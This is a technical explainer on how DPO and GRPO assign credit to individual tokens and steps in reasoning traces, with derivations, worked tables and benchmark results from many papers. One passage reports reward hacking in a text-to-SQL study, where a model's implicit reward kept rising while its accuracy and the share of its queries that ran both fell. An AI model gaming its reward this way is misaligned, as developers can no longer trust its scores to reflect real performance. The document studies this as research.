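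Length also affects the margin. If every token of a trace becomes 1% more probable, the log-ratio is about +2 for a trace of 200 tokens and about +20 for one of 2,000. With long traces, very small changes per token can therefore separate a pair and shrink its weight. To correct for this, some developers divide each log-ratio by the length of its trace. *Tulu 3*, a 2024 report on training open models, compared plain DPO, this variant and a third method called SimPO, and found that only the length-normalized variant improved on the starting model overall. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* uses the same variant to train OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It sets β to 5, which amounts to 0.025 per token for a trace of 200 tokens. Length normalization also gives tokens in longer traces less weight, as GRPO does.

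The first DPO update points in the same direction as the policy gradient if developers sampled the pairs from the model itself. If p is the model's success rate on the question, the average of ∇ log π(y) is ∇p/p over right traces and −∇p/(1 − p) over wrong ones. The difference is ∇p/(p(1 − p)), which points in the direction that raises the success rate fastest. After that update, the pairs no longer come from the current model, so the directions match only approximately.

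### Shared openings cancel

In this pair, the running example is the chosen trace. The rejected trace has the same first two steps, word for word, but never catches the error and ends with x = −1. The table shows the weights at the first update.

| Chosen trace | Rejected trace | Weight from chosen | Weight from rejected | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Multiply out the bracket, then collect terms. | The same | +0.05 | −0.05 | None |
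| 2. That gives 5 − 2x − 6 = 1. | The same | +0.05 | −0.05 | None |
| 3. No: −2 times −3 is +6, so 11 − 2x = 1. | So −2x − 1 = 1. | +0.05 | −0.05 | Correction up, continuing the error down |
| 4. So 2x = 10 and x = 5. | So −2x = 2 and x = −1. | +0.05 | −0.05 | Right ending up, wrong ending down |

In the first two steps, each token follows the same text in both traces, so its gradient is the same in both. The weights are equal and opposite, so the two contributions cancel exactly. This holds throughout training because both weights contain the same σ(−m). The shared tokens also cancel in the margin, so they don't affect the size of the update.

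This pair therefore teaches the model to recover from the sign error, but not to avoid it. DPO gives step 2 zero weight, although the step's exact advantage was −0.4. Zero is still closer to that value than the positive weight the step would get if only the chosen trace contained it. To teach the model to avoid the error, a pair has to split at step 2, with one trace expanding the bracket correctly and the other making the mistake. Step-DPO, a variant of DPO, builds such pairs on purpose.

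The cancellation stops at the first difference. Step 4 begins with "So" in both traces, but the text before that word differs, so its gradient differs too. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyzes pairs of responses that differ in a single token. If that token is the last one, DPO makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, as intended. If it comes in the middle, the identical text after it still affects the update, and under a simplifying assumption both responses are likely to become less probable.

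*TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in extracting structured records from text. Its chosen and rejected outputs share most of their formatting and differ in a few labels. Identical tokens before the first difference cancel, but the formatting after it still contributes much of the update. The paper calls this gradient dilution.

Two common changes to the loss break the exact cancellation. One is length normalization. If the chosen trace has 200 tokens, the rejected trace has 400 and β is 5, a shared token gets +0.0125 from the chosen trace and −0.00625 from the rejected one. The sign error would gain probability because the chosen trace is shorter. The other change is an extra term that raises the likelihood of the chosen trace, including its shared opening.

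*Marco-o1 v2* (2025) trains on pairs from a search tree, whose branches often share long openings, and masks the shared tokens so that they don't affect the gradient. Masking makes no difference when the loss depends only on the plain margin, because the shared tokens already cancel, but it can matter when the loss includes either of the two changes above.

Independently sampled traces seldom share a long opening. If two traces that have agreed so far pick the same next token 95% of the time, they agree on the first 20 tokens in 36% of cases and on the first 100 in only 0.6%. A different wording ends the cancellation even if the reasoning is the same. In most pairs, nearly every token in both traces therefore has a nonzero weight, and each token of a sign error that appears only in the chosen trace gets +0.05.

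### Pairs from right and wrong answers

Developers usually pair reasoning traces by their final answers alone, so a chosen trace can contain mistakes, and most of a rejected trace can be correct.

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta. For each of about 7,500 grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset, they sampled 30 solutions and made 10 pairs. They used a human-written solution as the chosen trace when the model never solved a problem, and they dropped problems it always solved. After each round of training, they sampled new solutions from the updated model, which also became the new reference policy. This makes DPO partly on-policy, because the pairs stay fixed within a round but change between rounds.

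Their loss added a likelihood term for the chosen trace, divided by its length. In a chosen trace of 200 tokens, the term adds 0.005 to the weight of every token. That is a tenth of DPO's weight at the start of training, but it doesn't shrink as the margin between the traces grows. When the margin reaches 3, the two weights are about equal.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|
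| Starting model | 55.6% | 12.5% |
| Plain DPO, one round | 61.8% | 12.4% |
| Imitating the chosen traces only | 65.2% | 16.8% |
| DPO plus likelihood term, one round | 73.1% | 17.7% |
| DPO plus likelihood term, last round | 81.6% | 20.8% |

Current models score far higher, but the differences between the methods are still informative. Plain DPO did worse than imitating the correct traces, and on MATH it didn't help. Combining the two objectives worked better than either alone. A second round with new pairs gave 78.0% on GSM8K, while doubling the first round's data with extra pairs from the same model gave 74.8%.

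Pang and colleagues saw similar gains on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where accuracy rose from 77.8% to 86.7% in three rounds. With four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so some of the chosen traces probably reached the right answer by luck, but training on them still improved the model. The method also ran short of data as the model got better. The number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 5,000 in the third because the model gave wrong answers to fewer questions.

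The likelihood term doesn't always help. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that adding it to an iterative form of DPO lowered accuracy. The paper concludes that the term helps when the starting model is substantially underfitted, meaning it hasn't yet learned enough from example solutions. This may explain part of the disagreement, but Pang and colleagues also ran plain DPO on a model that had already learned from the chosen traces, and that model reached only 60.3% on GSM8K.

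### DPO with and without written reasoning

In *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that adding written reasoning to the responses made DPO work better in text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query. If spreading one signal over many tokens were DPO's main weakness, the added reasoning should have made it work worse. They trained ten open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters on the Bird benchmark. A program labeled each response by running its query and comparing the result with that of the known correct query.

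In one version the models wrote only the query. In the other they first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned from solutions by GPT-4o-mini. When each model gave its single most likely response, DPO without reasoning lowered the accuracy of six of the ten models. With reasoning, all ten improved, by 0.8 to 4.5 percentage points. The benefit remained when a much weaker model wrote the example solutions, so it didn't depend on GPT-4o-mini's skill.

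The study examined one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, more closely. Without reasoning, its implicit reward for its own responses kept rising after its accuracy began to fall, which is a form of reward hacking. The share of its queries that failed to run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%. With reasoning, that share fell from 7.6% to 5.1%, and the implicit reward levelled off along with accuracy. Results also depended less on β with reasoning.

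The experiment doesn't isolate credit assignment, because written reasoning also changes how the model solves the problem. It does show that DPO can work better with longer responses and uniform weights. The correctness check also mislabeled some correct queries as rejected responses because they timed out on Bird's large databases.

### Where DPO is still in use

As of 2026, DPO is no longer the usual main method for training models to reason on problems with checkable answers. *What Broke & Why* notes that developers of such models often skip preference tuning and go straight to reinforcement learning. When developers do use DPO, they often apply it after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example traces, and before reinforcement learning.

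*Olmo 3* (December 2025), a report on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, gives a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's scores after each of these stages. The final stage used a modified form of GRPO.

| Benchmark | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
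| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |

DPO accounted for most of the gain on AIME 2025 and nearly all of the gain on LiveCodeBench, but it lowered the score on MATH. In each of the 200,000 pairs, the chosen trace came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The developers didn't choose the pairs by checking answers, so a chosen trace could end in a wrong answer. Training Olmo further to imitate the larger model's traces had made it worse, but the same kind of trace was useful when paired with a weaker one. The developers also found that it was important to stop DPO training early.

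*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO training on the same set of pairs. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its specialized parts. DPO lowered its accuracy below that of the fine-tuned model until the developers switched off the mechanisms that balance the load between those parts. After that, DPO made responses more helpful and preserved reasoning, which is a smaller benefit than Olmo 3's.

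*Thomson* (2026) uses DPO before reinforcement learning because DPO is a much cheaper way to prepare the model. Its second DPO stage trains on research tasks with tool use, in traces of up to 64,000 tokens. A single preference sets the weight of every token the model wrote in such a trace.

Smaller projects use DPO in other ways. *DiARC* (2026) pairs correct and incorrect outputs for abstract puzzles, where a wrong output often looks plausible but breaks the puzzle's rule. *LegalDrill* (2026), on legal reasoning in small models, describes the iterative approach, which uses the current model to produce new pairs in each round.

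*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) used DPO to repair an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model whose average score had fallen 20.5 points during fine-tuning. This raised the average from 49.0 to 59.2, recovering about half of the loss. But the pairs favored longer responses, and the model learned to ignore an explicit instruction about format. Because every token of a chosen response gets the same positive weight, DPO reinforces any consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses, including those the developers did not intend.

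## DPO's implicit token reward and whether it locates errors

DPO gives every token of a trace the same weight in an update. After training, though, anyone can compare the trained model with the reference policy at each token, and the result varies along the trace:

r̂ₜ = β log( π(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ) )

This is the token's implicit reward. It is positive if training made the token more probable in its context and negative if training made it less probable. The token rewards in a trace add up to the trace's implicit reward.

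DPO weights all tokens equally, but their rewards differ because the same weight can change some tokens' log-probabilities more than others'. If the reference policy gave a token a probability of 0.99, its log-probability can rise by at most log(1/0.99), or about 0.01, while that of a token with a probability of 0.11 can rise by up to 2.2. It remains to be seen whether the high rewards fall on the steps that helped and the low rewards on the steps that hurt.

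### Reading logits as Q-values

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues argue that the implicit token reward is a form of credit. They keep DPO's objective, the expected reward minus a KL penalty, but treat each token as a separate action. Earlier work on reinforcement learning had already found the form of the best policy for this objective:

π\*(a | s) = exp( (Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)) / β ), with V\*(s) = β log Σₐ exp( Q\*(s, a) / β )

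Q\*(s, a) is the expected total reward from token a onwards under the best policy, including the penalty. V\*(s) is a smoothed maximum of these Q-values over all next tokens.

A language model computes its probabilities in the same way. It gives each token a raw score, called a logit, then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results. We can therefore read the logits, multiplied by β, as Q\*-values. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, each set of Q\*-values belongs to exactly one reward function, so any language model is the best policy for some reward.

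The next premise is the usual relation between a Q-value and the value that follows it:

Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + β log π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) + V\*(sₜ₊₁)

Taking the logarithm of the first formula and substituting gives

β log( π\*(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V\*(sₜ₊₁) − V\*(sₜ)

The left side is the implicit token reward, and the right side has the form of an advantage: the token's reward plus the change in value it causes. When these implicit rewards are summed over a whole trace, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus V\*(s₀). V\*(s₀) then cancels between the two traces of a pair, as β log Z did in the original derivation, and the result is DPO's ordinary loss.

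This derivation establishes the form of the token reward but not its quality, since even a model with random parameters is the best policy for some reward. The token reward tracks correct reasoning only if the model learns a reward that does so from the preference pairs.

### The token reward after ideal training

Suppose training did reach the best policy for an outcome reward of 1 or 0. The reward then arrives only at the end, so a step's implicit reward is the change in V\* (with the outcome reward standing in for V\* at the end). If the reference policy succeeds with probability p from some point, the value there is

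V\* = β log( 1 − p + p·exp(1/β) )

The table applies this to the running example, using the values from the first section as the reference policy's chances of success.

| Step | Exact advantage | Implicit reward, β = 1 | Implicit reward, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set-up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Sign error | −0.4 | −0.46 | −0.16 |
| 3. Error caught | +0.8 | +0.78 | +0.22 |
| 4. Answer | +0.1 | +0.07 | +0.01 |

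Under ideal training, the implicit reward locates the sign error even though the trace ends in the right answer. When β is small, each step's reward is close to β times the logarithm of the factor by which the step changes the chance of success. The sign error cuts that chance from 0.5 to 0.1, so the ideal model makes the error a fifth as often as the reference policy does, one time in 25 instead of one in five.

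### Why preferences leave the division open

Many different step rewards produce the same preferences. Reward shaping adds Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) to each token's reward, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each partial text and is zero once the trace is complete. These additions telescope, so the total reward of every trace for a question changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and comparisons between traces stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues rely on a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues that the best policy also stays the same.

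Here are three equivalent rewards for the running example:

| Step | Outcome only | Φ equal to the value | Φ = 0.9 just after the sign error, 0 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set-up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Sign error | 0 | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| 3. Error caught | 0 | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| 4. Answer | 1 | +0.1 | +1 |

The last column rewards the mistake and penalizes the correction, but it ranks all traces exactly as the other two columns do. We therefore can't tell from preferences between whole traces which of these rewards the labeler had in mind.

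The log-ratio is ambiguous because the data is limited. Shaping alone doesn't make it ambiguous, since all three rewards have the same best policy and so the same implicit token rewards. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two totals for each pair in the dataset. A model can therefore reach the required margin by raising the probability of the corrected algebra, of the word "No", or of formatting that successful traces happen to share. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, describe the credit of individual steps as "weakly identified" for this reason. Which tokens get credit depends on which patterns recur across the pairs and how the network generalizes from them.

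### Early evidence from colored tokens

Rafailov and colleagues examined the implicit token rewards of a 2.8-billion-parameter DPO model trained to summarize Reddit posts. In their main example, someone had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and been offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers changed a correct summary to say that the offer was $250,000 and the job was a management position, then colored each token by its implicit reward. The tokens of both errors stood out, while the rewards of the other tokens changed little.

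Rafailov and colleagues call this evidence qualitative and ask for a larger study. The example also has little to do with mathematical reasoning. A reader can find both errors by comparing the summary with the post, whereas finding a sign error requires checking a deduction.

DPO's token rewards look worse in an example from grade-school mathematics. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, compared the rewards on a chosen and a rejected solution to a GSM8K problem. The rewards were large on line breaks in both solutions but not on important amounts such as "$7" and "$133". Chen and colleagues blame the use of one model for both generating and scoring text, since a confident model can give a wrong token a high probability. They also suspect that dividing by the reference policy's probability produces outliers. Their alternative,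 Q-RM, trains a separate scoring model on the preference pairs.

### Token rewards that change during training

Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, suggest that such noise occurs early in training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO on 2,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, and measured the token rewards of 200 samples at 15 checkpoints. The tokens with the largest absolute rewards overlapped by only 56% between early and late training. The ranking of tokens gradually approached that of the final checkpoint.

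This shows that a token reward measured early in training soon goes out of date. It is weaker evidence that the late rewards are correct, because checkpoints that converge will come to resemble the last one whether the largest rewards end up on decisive words or on line breaks.

Se-DPO uses the changing rewards to set the weights in the loss. It multiplies each token's implicit reward by a credit cₜ before computing the margin:

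m = Σₜ cₜ r̂ₜ (chosen) − Σₜ cₜ r̂ₜ (rejected)

Ordinary DPO gives every token the same credit, cₜ = 1. Zhao and colleagues derive that a token's credit should be proportional to the size of its true reward divided by the variance of the noise in order to keep noise in the margin low. Neither quantity is observable, so they substitute the size of the current implicit reward and the reference policy's entropy at that token. A very small network turns these two numbers into a credit, and the credits in each response average 1. Roughly the first 4% of training uses ordinary DPO because all implicit rewards start at zero.

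The results below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with preferences from a reward model called ArmoRM. The first two benchmarks measure how often a judge prefers the model's answer to one from a version of GPT-4.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| Credits frozen after the first 4% | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

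Updating the credits helped far more than computing them once. Se-DPO gave longer answers than DPO, but still led by about nine points on AlpacaEval 2 after a correction for length. The fall on MT-Bench, from 8.0 to 7.4 with preferences from a different reward model, is more relevant to reasoning. Zhao and colleagues break down Se-DPO's result in that setting by category, and it scored 9.6 for writing but 4.5 for reasoning and 3.9 for mathematics. Without the same breakdown for DPO, we can't tell how much of the weakness in mathematics the new credits caused. The scores also don't show that the credits found mathematical errors.

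In Se-DPO's formula, a token's credit grows with the size of its current reward, so if an irrelevant token has a large reward, Se-DPO may increase that token's influence. Dividing by noise helps only when the irrelevant token's reward is also noisy.

### Sensitivity to wording

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined how well implicit rewards carry over to new text. They compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of the response. They trained both kinds from the same language models, with the same data and loss.

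In a controlled experiment by Razin and colleagues, the chosen responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones got only about 2% right. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had pushed the implicit models toward ranking the paraphrases in the wrong order.

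Their analysis of a single update explains how this can happen. The probabilities of all next tokens add up to 1, so making one token more probable makes its alternatives less probable, including those that mean the same. An explicit reward model has no such constraint, and similar meanings tend to have similar internal representations. In the running example, DPO might raise the reward for the "No" that opens the correction and so lower the reward for the same correction opening with "Wait".

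The weakness is specific to changes in wording. When the test moved to a different domain, such as from general chat to mathematics or code, implicit reward models did as well as explicit ones or better. These experiments also scored whole responses, so although they make it plausible that token rewards depend on surface features, they don't measure how often those rewards miss a faulty step.

### Process rewards from outcome labels

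If the implicit reward divided credit correctly, it would provide a process reward model (PRM) without any step labels. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed such a model in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* and called it an implicit PRM. They train a model on whole traces, using either DPO or a loss that classifies each trace as right or wrong, and then score each step by the log-ratio of its tokens.

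Their justification is an identity. Let r(y) be the implicit reward of a complete trace, and average over the ways in which the reference policy might continue a given prefix, meaning the trace so far:

β log E[ exp( r(y)/β ) ] = β log( π(prefix) / π_ref(prefix) )

It holds because exp(r(y)/β) is the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). Averaging that ratio over the reference policy's continuations of a prefix gives the prefix's ratio times the sum of π's probabilities for all continuations, which is 1. The prefix's log-ratio is therefore a kind of expected reward, between the average and the maximum over continuations.

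But r(y) here is the model's own score for the trace, which may not reflect whether the answer is right. The identity holds for any two language models, trained or not. The model scores a prefix accurately only if it also scores the prefix's possible continuations accurately, and the training data contains almost none of them.

Yuan and colleagues trained the implicit PRM on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. They used it to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions to MATH problems, judging each solution by its lowest-scoring step. Averaged over three solution-writing models, the DPO version picked a correct answer 50.4% of the time and the classification version 48.4%. Their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, which labels steps by sampling continuations, reached 47.8%. It took about 39 times as much computation for data collection and training as the classification version.

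Picking a good solution doesn't require knowing where a bad one went wrong. Before Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, selecting solutions by the model's own log-probabilities gave 45.8% accuracy, compared with about 39% for choosing one at random. More than half of the improvement over random choice was therefore available without the new token rewards.

The model's ability to score solutions also didn't match its ability to write them. After DPO, the scoring model's own accuracy on MATH problems fell from 45.2% to 25.8%. Razin and colleagues found an extreme case in a graph puzzle, where an implicit reward model distinguished valid solutions from invalid ones 99.3% of the time but couldn't write any valid ones.

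### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench directly tests whether a model can locate errors in mathematical solutions. The model has to name the first wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with an error and on solutions without one, so it can't do well by always giving the same verdict. An F1 of 42 could mean 42% accuracy on both kinds, or 30% on one and 72% on the other.

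Gao and colleagues ran this test on DPO's implicit reward. For each of four models, they sampled five traces per problem, paired one correct trace with one incorrect trace, and trained with DPO. They then summed the token rewards within each step and converted the sum into a probability that the step was correct. The table gives the average F1 over the benchmark's four problem sets.

| Model | No preference training (EndoRM) | DPO | Q-RM | Every prefix trained (IPVRM) |
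|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.6 | 27.8 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.8 | 42.4 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.8 | 31.9 | 37.7 | 38.3 |

EndoRM takes its rewards from a model trained only to imitate example solutions. It located errors slightly better than DPO on the two smallest models. DPO did much better than EndoRM on Qwen3-8B, so the implicit reward contains some information about errors, at least in a larger model. Yuan and colleagues' classification version came within 2.4 points of DPO on every model.

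The last column shows IPVRM, Gao and colleagues' own method. It keeps the log-ratio but trains the score of every prefix to predict the final outcome, whereas DPO constrains only the total at the end. Each prefix is labelled with the outcome of its trace, so a single label can be misleading, but the average over many traces is the prefix's value. In the running example, the prefix that ends with the sign error is labelled "right" because this trace recovered. Only one in ten traces with that prefix recovers, so its labels average 0.1.

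The two objectives differed much less in ranking whole solutions than in locating errors. On Qwen3-8B, DPO picked the right answer 46.7% of the time and IPVRM 46.8%, although IPVRM was three points better at locating errors. Gao and colleagues also varied which prefixes counted most in training, and on both models they tried, emphasizing late prefixes gave the best ranking, while emphasizing early ones gave the best error location. So a reward model's success at choosing among finished answers does not reliably indicate how good its step rewards are.

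The test puts DPO at a disadvantage in two ways. The models learned from traces with labeled parts such as "ASSESS" and "VERIFY", but ProcessBench solutions are formatted differently, so part of the shortfall may come from the sensitivity to surface form that Razin and colleagues describe. The benchmark also marks correctness, so it counts mistakes that the policy nearly always repairs, but even an ideally trained model would give those mistakes a reward near zero.

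The rule for turning scores into verdicts also matters. When Gao and colleagues judged a step by the log-ratio of everything up to that point, DPO's F1 on Qwen3-0.6B dropped from 27.8 to 23.2. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tries several rules for outcome-trained reward models, which take the difference or ratio between the scores at the ends of neighbouring steps. For each model, it picks the rule and threshold with the highest F1 on the benchmark's grade-school problems.

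Even the improved rewards are coarse. Gao and colleagues cut off traces at random points, tried the five likeliest next tokens and had the model finish once from each. IPVRM's score for the prefix had some power to predict success. Given one continuation that succeeded and one that failed, it ranked them correctly 64% of the time. The change in score from a single token barely correlated with the outcome (0.02). One continuation per token is a noisy measure, and few single tokens decide whether a problem is solved, but the result doesn't support treating these changes as exact advantages.

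Adding DPO's token rewards to GRPO, which otherwise used only answer checks, raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks from 33.5% to 34.3% for Qwen3-8B but lowered it from 9.8% to 8.8% for Llama-3.2-3B. With IPVRM's rewards instead, the averages were 36.3% and 9.9%, respectively.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, attribute the problem to adding up step scores. Comparing the total with the outcome gives every step equal credit in training. They propose scoring a trace by its worst step instead. Their model predicts the probability that each prefix already contains an error, then combines these predictions in an average that favours the highest ones. Training needs only the final answer's label. Taking the maximum failed because the model learned to assess only the last prefix. With the softer average, the method located errors better than earlier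 models trained on outcomes.

The principle assumes that a trace with a right answer has no wrong steps, but the running example contains a sign error and still reaches the right answer. A model trained on its label would learn that the prefix with that error contains no mistake. Jia and colleagues leave self-correction out of their main account and handle it in an appendix by changing how they represent the trace.

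Models trained on step labels still do best at locating errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had extra large-scale step supervision, scored highest overall on ProcessBench. However, a model trained on automatically generated step labels scored very low.

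## What "uniform credit" means, and why it can still teach single steps

GRPO and DPO give every token of a trace the same weight, yet DPO's token rewards still come out unequal. The complaint that these methods treat all tokens alike can therefore mean several things:

- Every token gets the same weight in the update.
- Every token's probability changes by the same amount.
- Over many traces, training teaches the same lesson about every step.

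Only the statement about weights is true of standard GRPO, and it ignores the differences that clipping and the KL penalty introduce.

### Equal weights, unequal changes

Writing z for a logit, the raw score behind a token's probability, and a for the token in the trace, the slopes of that token's log-probability are

∂ log π(a) / ∂z(a) = 1 − π(a), and ∂ log π(a) / ∂z(j) = −π(j) for every other token j

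An update with weight w therefore raises the token's own logit in proportion to w(1 − π(a)). For a token with probability 0.99, the increase is 0.01w. For one with probability 0.11, such as the word that opens the correction in the running example, it is 0.89w, or 89 times as large.

The table shows one update when the model has only two tokens to choose from. The weight times the learning rate is 0.1 in every row.

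| Probability before | Push on the token's logit | Probability after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.0122 | +22% |
| 0.11 | 0.089 | 0.129 | +17% |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.227 | +13% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.525 | +5% |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.99002 | +0.002% |

The update barely changes the probabilities of near-certain tokens, such as the second half of a common word. It mainly affects positions where several tokens were plausible, including both the sign error and its correction.

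The table assumes each logit can change independently. In a real network all tokens share the same parameters, so an update for one token also changes the others. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, measured how much this matters in GRPO. They proved that, under mild conditions on the network, the size of a token's gradient at any layer lies between two multiples of 1 − π. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out who always lies and who always tells the truth. Updating only tokens with probability below 0.25 changed the model in nearly the same way as updating all of them. The probabilities of tokens above 0.75 changed more when training left those tokens out than when it updated only them.

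Equal weights don't guarantee that token probabilities change by the same amount, or even in the same direction. Likely tokens can become less probable even when their trace has a positive advantage. In such traces, slightly fewer than half of the tokens with probability above 0.75 became more probable after an update.

Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. Advantage Reweighting multiplies each token's advantage by απ + (1 − α), where π is the token's probability. With α at 0.3, the value used for the puzzles, a token with a probability of 0.11 keeps 73% of its weight and one with 0.99 keeps nearly all of it. Low-Probability Token Isolation (Lopti) updates the model on unlikely tokens first and likely ones afterwards. With a 3-billion-parameter model, Advantage Reweighting improved GRPO's puzzle results by 35.9%, Lopti by 38.5%, and the two together by 46.2%. The gains in mathematics were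 small. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on one dataset, average accuracy rose from 39.0% to 40.0% with Advantage Reweighting and 39.6% with Lopti. With another dataset, it rose from 39.8% to 41.1% and 40.7%, respectively. Neither method accounts for whether a token helped, and Advantage Reweighting would weaken the update from a rare correction.

The 80/20 rule, which trains only on high-entropy tokens, seems to contradict these results, since high-entropy tokens are often unlikely. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) traces the conflict to the number of updates per batch of traces, which was 2 in the study of unlikely tokens and 16 in the study of high-entropy tokens. After many updates on one batch, the probability ratios of unlikely tokens spread widely, and clipping removes many of these tokens from the update, so likely tokens dominate it. The same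 formula with the same weights can therefore produce updates dominated by different tokens, depending on how often training reuses a batch.

### Why the average lesson differs between steps

Suppose GRPO trains on traces from the current policy, subtracts a fixed baseline b for the question, and makes no other adjustment. Every token of a trace then has the weight R − b. Take one particular token a after one particular text s, and average its weight over all the traces that contain both:

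E[ R − b | s, a ] = Q(s, a) − b = A(s, a) + ( V(s) − b )

The first equality is the definition of the Q-value, and the second adds and subtracts V(s). The leftover part, V(s) − b, depends on the text before the token but not on the token itself. That makes it a baseline, and baselines contribute nothing to the expected update. It follows that

E[ Σₜ (R − b) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ] = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

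On average, the update under uniform credit (left side) equals the update using each token's exact advantage (right side).

Schulman and colleagues state that a token's weight gives the right expected update if it is an unbiased estimate of the Q-value minus any function of what came before the token. The final reward meets this condition at every position, because the rest of the trace is a random sample of how the policy continues from there.

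In the running example, the policy makes the sign error one time in five, so about 20 of 100 traces contain it. Two of those traces recover and get +0.5, which reinforces the error, while 18 fail and get −0.5, which discourages it. The average is (2 × 0.5 − 18 × 0.5)/20, or −0.4, which is the exact advantage.

| Step | Weight in this trace | Average weight over traces that share the text so far | Exact advantage | Offset |
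|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set-up | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Sign error | +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3. Error caught | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| 4. Answer | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

At step 3, the average weight is only half the advantage. The baseline of 0.5 is right for the start of the question but too high after the error, when the chance of success is 0.1. The offset is the difference, 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4.

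That offset applies to everything the policy might write at that point. Suppose it either catches the error, one time in nine, or carries on and fails. Carrying on has an average weight of −0.5 and an exact advantage of −0.1, so it is also off by −0.4. The gap between the two options is 0.9 by either measure. Only the gap matters, because the two probabilities must add up to 1 and training can't lower both. The offset's contributions to the logit of the correction cancel, with (1/9) × (−0.4) × (8/9) coming from traces that catch the error and (8/9) × (−0.4) × (−1/9) from traces that don't.

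In a small batch, the two options rarely appear in exactly these proportions, so the cancellation is incomplete. The remainder is noise rather than bias, so it shrinks as the model produces more traces.

Mishra and colleagues call uniform credit a "credit assignment failure", but in their own derivation the final reward is an unbiased sample of the Q-value at each token, which limits this criticism. They are right that a single trace can't show which of its tokens mattered. They also argue that GRPO becomes biased in tasks with several turns and a reward after each, because it credits an action with rewards that came before it and compares the total with the value at the start. The error they calculate consists of past rewards plus a difference between two values, all fixed before the model acts, so by the same proof it adds noise to the update but no bias.

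### What breaks the equality

The proof covers a simpler method than GRPO as DeepSeek defined it. Liu and colleagues conclude from the same derivation that the objective should not divide by the standard deviation or the length. These two divisions affect steps very differently.

Take the standard deviation first, with rewards of 1 or 0. Let w₁ and w₀ be the average weights that GRPO gives to right and wrong traces for a question. A token's average weight is then

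w₀ + (w₁ − w₀) Q(s, a)

because the other traces in the group are independent of what follows the token. The constant w₀ acts as a baseline, so the question's expected update is the policy gradient multiplied by w₁ − w₀. The division changes how much the question counts compared with other questions, but it doesn't change how the steps within the question compare.

*SocialRL* (2026) similarly concludes that, for large groups and more general rewards, the division only rescales the gradient, apart from an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/G. *REINFORCE++* (2025) proves that GRPO's normalized advantage is a biased estimate for any finite group. With rewards of 1 or 0, however, this bias can't turn a helpful step into a harmful one.

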